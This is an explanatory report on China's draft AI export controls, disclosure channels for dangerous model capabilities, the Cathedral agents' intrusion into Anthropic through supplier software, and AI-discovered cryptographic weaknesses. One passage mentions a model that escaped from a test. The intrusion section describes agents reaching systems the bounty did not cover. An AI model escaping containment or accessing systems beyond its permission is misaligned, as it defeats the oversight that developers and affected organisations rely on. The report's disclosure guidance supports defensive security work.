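The cyber entries are the best evidence that the proposal is partly about safety, because the ministry gives a specific reason for them that resembles Western governments' worries about criminals using AI. Yuyuan Tantian also argues for combining controls with openness. It says that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights let more researchers and governments check models for themselves. This is true, and CAISI and AISI tested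 Chinese models that way, though only after their release.

The proposal also has a large gap as safety policy, because its controls don't cover criminals who download a public model or use a hosted one. It would do more to stop a company from selling an unpublished attack system to a foreign customer. That could matter, but the systems attackers were known to be using in 2026 included many free tools.

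The rest of the list looks more like industrial policy, because export controls on solar-cell production and chip design do nothing to prevent hacking. The previous revision of the catalogue, in July 2025, added technology for making battery materials. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who say China needs such updates to prevent the "outflow of core technologies", now that it exports advanced technology as well as importing it. Officials and experts in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also mention protecting core technologies, along with national security and continued openness.

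China may also intend the controls as a bargaining tool. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, China added personalised recommendation technology to the same catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the new controls could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. Beijing could offer that access in return for concessions, such as looser US limits on chip sales.

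The ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. Officials started drafting it before Washington's July dispute over Kimi K3, which gives the ministry's account some support. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's "non-discriminatory" technical standards with US rules that favour allies. But the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China would favour its partners too.

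A desire to protect Chinese technology explains the list as a whole better than safety concerns do, but safety is the most convincing reason for the two cyber entries. A bargaining motive is harder to establish, because the controls would give Beijing much the same leverage even if it adopted them for other reasons.

### The incident channel and the final catalogue

In September 2026, a month before the proposal, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. They had already agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

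Such a channel could be useful if a model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into systems in the other country. A quick explanation might keep the victim's government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. Either government could also use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous model before its release, but only if it knew about the model and was willing to reveal what it knew. Talking about incidents is much easier than agreeing on which model weights to keep private, so the channel does little to answer Saxe's doubts about cooperation.

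The Chinese ministries stopped taking comments on their proposal on 15 November. Their announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty lasts until the catalogue takes effect. The lawyers who helped draft the proposal want clearer instructions for companies. The ministry expects each exporter to judge whether its technology is on the list, so the developer of a new open-weight model has to decide whether the model's programming ability amounts to "malicious code generation".

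## How to report a dangerous capability, and to whom

China's draft leaves exporters to judge and report what their own technology can do. But the first person to notice a dangerous capability may be an outside researcher or a worried employee. That person has often found both a flaw in a product, which only the vendor can patch, and a model that can exploit it, which only the developer can change or delay.

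### Where to send a report

| Recipient | What it can do | What to send | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Patch the flaw and warn customers | Affected version, steps to reproduce the flaw, likely harm | By convention, often 90 days until publication |
| National coordinator, such as CISA | Find the right vendor, press it to act, publish a warning | The same, with a record of attempts to reach the vendor | CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to reach an unresponsive vendor |
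| Model developer | Delay a release, retrain the model, tighten filters | Model version, settings, full record of the test, success rate | Varies by programme |
| Hosting platform | Remove or restrict a file | The file's address, the rule it breaks, signs of use in attacks | Usually no promised deadline |
| CAISI or AISI | Repeat the test, advise governments and developers | The test record and a comparison with other models | None |
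| Statutory incident office | Investigate, and in the EU order corrective measures | What happened, who suffered harm, why a model seems responsible | Binds companies, not outside reporters |
| Public consultation | Change a rule before it takes effect | The wording at issue and a case it would affect | Closing date in the notice |
| Legislator | Question officials, fund agencies, change the law | A short brief with a specific request | Depends on hearings and bills |

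Many vendors publish a contact address in a file called security.txt, at a standard place on their website. Anthropic's file, for example, links to a reporting form and a disclosure policy, and gives an expiry date so that readers know when to check for a newer version. Google's Project Zero made the 90-day limit for patching well known. If the vendor patches in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing details, but it gives vendors only seven days to patch when attackers are already using the flaw.

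Some companies fix a flaw without announcing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a researcher who reported flaws in three companies' AI agents. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed his finding as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid him $500. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that scanning software uses to recognise a known flaw. Customers still using an old version might never learn that they were exposed.

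A national coordinator is most useful when a vendor doesn't answer or when many products share a flaw. It can publish a warning but generally can't make a vendor write a patch. Coordinators also depend on public money, and the programme that issues CVE numbers nearly lost its US funding in April 2025.

Developers' reporting programmes are often narrower than they look. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a disclosure policy, bug bounties and other ways for outsiders to report problems. But its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open only to accepted applicants, covers jailbreaks of one set of filters, and pays according to the company's "sole criteria and discretion". A finding that a model is better at building exploits than its developer reported is neither a jailbreak nor a flaw in the company's computers, so it would have to go through a more general channel for safety concerns.

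Hosting platforms will rarely remove a general-purpose model because of its capabilities, since rules such as GitHub's concern the platform's use in an attack. CAISI and AISI are better placed to judge a capability, but they can't stop a release and have no duty to publish what they find.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. An incident generally means something has already gone wrong, so a capability that nobody has misused may not count. Consultations and legislators can address dangers that have not yet caused harm, but they are slow. Comments submitted to a consultation usually become public, so they should never contain details of an unpatched flaw.

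### What protects the reporter

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. Belgium went further in 2023 with a law that protects people who search for flaws without permission, if they report quickly, do no more than necessary and don't publish without the national cybersecurity centre's consent.

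Companies can also promise not to take legal action against researchers, which is known as a safe harbour. The promise covers only what the company controls. If a researcher reaches the company's data through a supplier's software, the promise does not bind the supplier.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who work for or with a developer, such as those who use the EU AI Office's confidential reporting tool, so an outside researcher usually can't rely on them. Telling a regulator or a legislator also doesn't excuse an earlier break-in.

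The safest course is to run an open-weight model on one's own computer against one's own copy of a product. This avoids entering anyone else's system, though the product's licence may still forbid reverse engineering.

### Standard reports, safe harbour and coordination

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) compared flaw reporting for general-purpose AI with reporting in software security and found AI far behind. It proposed a standard report form and rules on what researchers may do while testing. A report would identify the system and version, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, a single alarming answer is weak evidence, so the reporter should also show how often the problem occurs.

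They also wanted developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and give researchers a safe harbour. Without one, a researcher who tests a closed model's safeguards may break its terms of use and lose the account they need for the work.

They also proposed better infrastructure for sharing reports among everyone affected. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and many businesses may have built products on the same model. Sharing reports is especially important for open-weight models, because the developer can't correct the copies and each company running one has to act for itself. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so someone has to decide who needs the full details and who only needs a warning.

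In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to relax some restrictive terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and the promises cover only AI systems the company owns or controls.

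By May, Anthropic had closed its separate disclosure programme and moved its reports into its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). That month it also relaxed the confidentiality terms of Project Glasswing, which had required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that partners can now share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

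Coordination between developers shows less sign of progress. The clearinghouse in the US executive order of June 2026 deals with flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in the models themselves. Bounty rules can even hinder coordination. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw until Anthropic has confirmed in writing that they may. A researcher who finds a bypass that works on models from Anthropic and three other companies would need that confirmation before warning the other three.

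### A worked example

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon runs a newly published open-weight model against her own copy of a Canadian company's file-transfer server. In three of ten attempts, the model builds a working exploit for a flaw the company has not patched.

1. She first reproduces the result herself on an isolated machine. She records the exact model file, the software around it, her instructions and every attempt, including the failures. She doesn't try the exploit on anyone else's server.

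2. She tells the vendor the same day, through its security address. The vendor comes first because only it can fix the product. It needs the affected version, the steps that trigger the flaw and a proof of concept, preferably encrypted. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy sets a good standard for flaws found with AI: a person should review each report, suggest a fix where possible, and send reports at a pace the maintainers can handle.

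3. She tells the vendor that a public model found the flaw, and proposes a deadline. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one working exploit (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This is a reason to ask for 45 days instead of 90. But a rushed patch that breaks the server would also harm customers, so she should be ready to extend the deadline if the vendor is making progress.

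4. If a week passes without an answer, she contacts a national coordinator and includes a record of her messages. If she sees signs that attackers are using the flaw, she contacts the coordinator at once.

5. She then tells the model's developer and AISI or CAISI about the capability, without identifying the unpatched flaw. She can demonstrate it by running the model on a flaw that another vendor has already fixed. She should run the same test on older models, because if they do equally well, the new release has added little risk. The developer can't withdraw the copies, but it can tighten its own service and test its next model more carefully.

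6. Once the patch is out, she and the vendor publish an advisory with a CVE number, the affected versions and instructions for updating. She waits perhaps another 30 days before explaining the flaw in detail. She can publish the model's success rate, but leaves out the finished exploit and the instructions that produced it.

The deadline may pass without a patch, as it could for many of the flaws Anthropic has reported to overstretched maintainers. Anthropic publishes details of findings on its disclosure dashboard after their disclosure window has closed. The researcher could instead publish a short warning and a way to reduce the risk, such as taking the server off the public internet, and withhold the steps that trigger the flaw. Even a short warning shows attackers where to look, but after 45 days customers have a strong claim to know they are exposed.

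The order changes if the weights are not yet public. If she is testing the model for its developer, she should tell the developer and the vendor on the same day, because the developer can still keep the weights private until the vendor has a patch. Her contract may restrict whom else she can tell, so she should get permission in advance to contact affected vendors and an evaluator.

The planned release date matters more than the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. If the developer intends to publish in two weeks, the researcher should ask in writing for a delay and explain what would make release safer, such as a finished patch or a test showing that other public models can already do the same. If the developer refuses, AISI or CAISI can examine the evidence. The EU AI Office may also be able to act if the model falls under the AI Act. Describing the exploit publicly to force a delay would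 give attackers the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, tested some of these rules in October 2026. While taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, it used AI agents to look for a way into the company, and they found one in under 12 hours through business software made by other companies. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the information the agents could reach.

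Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. A spokesperson said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

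The repair seems to have gone well. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Cathedral notified the software vendors without naming them publicly. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good research practice requires. Outsiders can't tell who is right without a full log of the agents' actions.

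Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, in a copy from December 2025, excludes systems that third parties own, operate or control, and directs researchers to follow those parties' own disclosure rules. Unless the bounty had broader terms, Anthropic's permission did not cover the suppliers' software. But criminals commonly break into companies through their suppliers, and a test that excludes suppliers will miss this route. Companies would do better to get their main suppliers' consent to joint tests in advance. A researcher who reaches a supplier's system without such consent should stop at the first proof of access and ask before going further.

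Cathedral and Anthropic both had an interest in how the public saw the episode. Cathedral had raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation depends partly on keeping its models secure. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view is more useful than either company's account, though he was judging Cathedral's version of events.

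### Weaknesses in cryptography

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government in 2026 are in the mathematics of cryptography, which keeps online messages private and proves who sent them. No single vendor could patch them, because everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it.

Anthropic had published earlier results openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

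The later findings concerned cryptography that protects the internet today. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some time away, though the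 agencies did not explain this.

The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. According to VandeHei, one reason for the request was that officials feared China could steal the work.

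VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had paused, but *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Reuters as confirming that they had. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, promptly told the government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not mention a pause, but they restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and exact timelines, and promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

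The companies partly followed coordinated disclosure. They told a body that could organise a response, kept back the means of attack, and gave the public a remedy. But they didn't name any affected algorithm or announce a date for publishing more, so a bank has less information for deciding which systems to replace first. The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders would like. An agreed publication date, or a second recipient with only a defensive role, would reduce that risk.

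Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptographic methods earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The joint statement supports the second point. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory abroad probably can too.

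Her argument is weaker when the concern is theft. Although a pause can't keep a rival from making the same discovery, it can prevent the theft of a finished attack that the rival would otherwise have needed years to develop. The case for limiting work that turns a known weakness into a practical attack is therefore stronger than the case for stopping the search for weaknesses. But these kinds of work are hard to separate, since researchers often have to develop an attack to learn how serious a weakness is.

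### Evidence that policymakers can use

An official who reads that "open models let anyone hack hospitals" can't check the claim or tell what to do about it. The researcher in Lisbon could give a committee something more useful after her tests on the patched flaw:

> The new model built a working exploit in six of 20 attempts on our own server. The best older open-weight model did so once. We tested one flaw in one product. An independent laboratory has our full records but has not yet repeated the test. Our company sells security testing. We ask the committee to fund repairs to widely used open-source software and a larger test by CAISI.

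The claim is narrow enough to check. Six successes in 20 attempts is a 30% success rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. She should report this uncertainty and run more attempts before claiming that the new model is stronger.

Some kinds of results are easier for outsiders to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the July findings, explains that the attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Policymakers who can't judge the mathematics can still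 ask who has checked it and how.

Financial interests belong in the brief, where readers can take them into account. Goldwasser's article states that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and that she names the company in the piece. The disclosure lets readers look harder at the parts of her argument that would help her business, without weakening the argument itself.

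A report should ask for something the recipient has the power to do. CISA can warn the owners of a vulnerable product, and CAISI can repeat a test. A committee can pay for repairs or call officials to a hearing, and an export control office can revise a rule, as BIS did after receiving comments on its 2015 draft. A request to delay a release has to reach the developer, or a regulator with power over the developer, before the weights are published.
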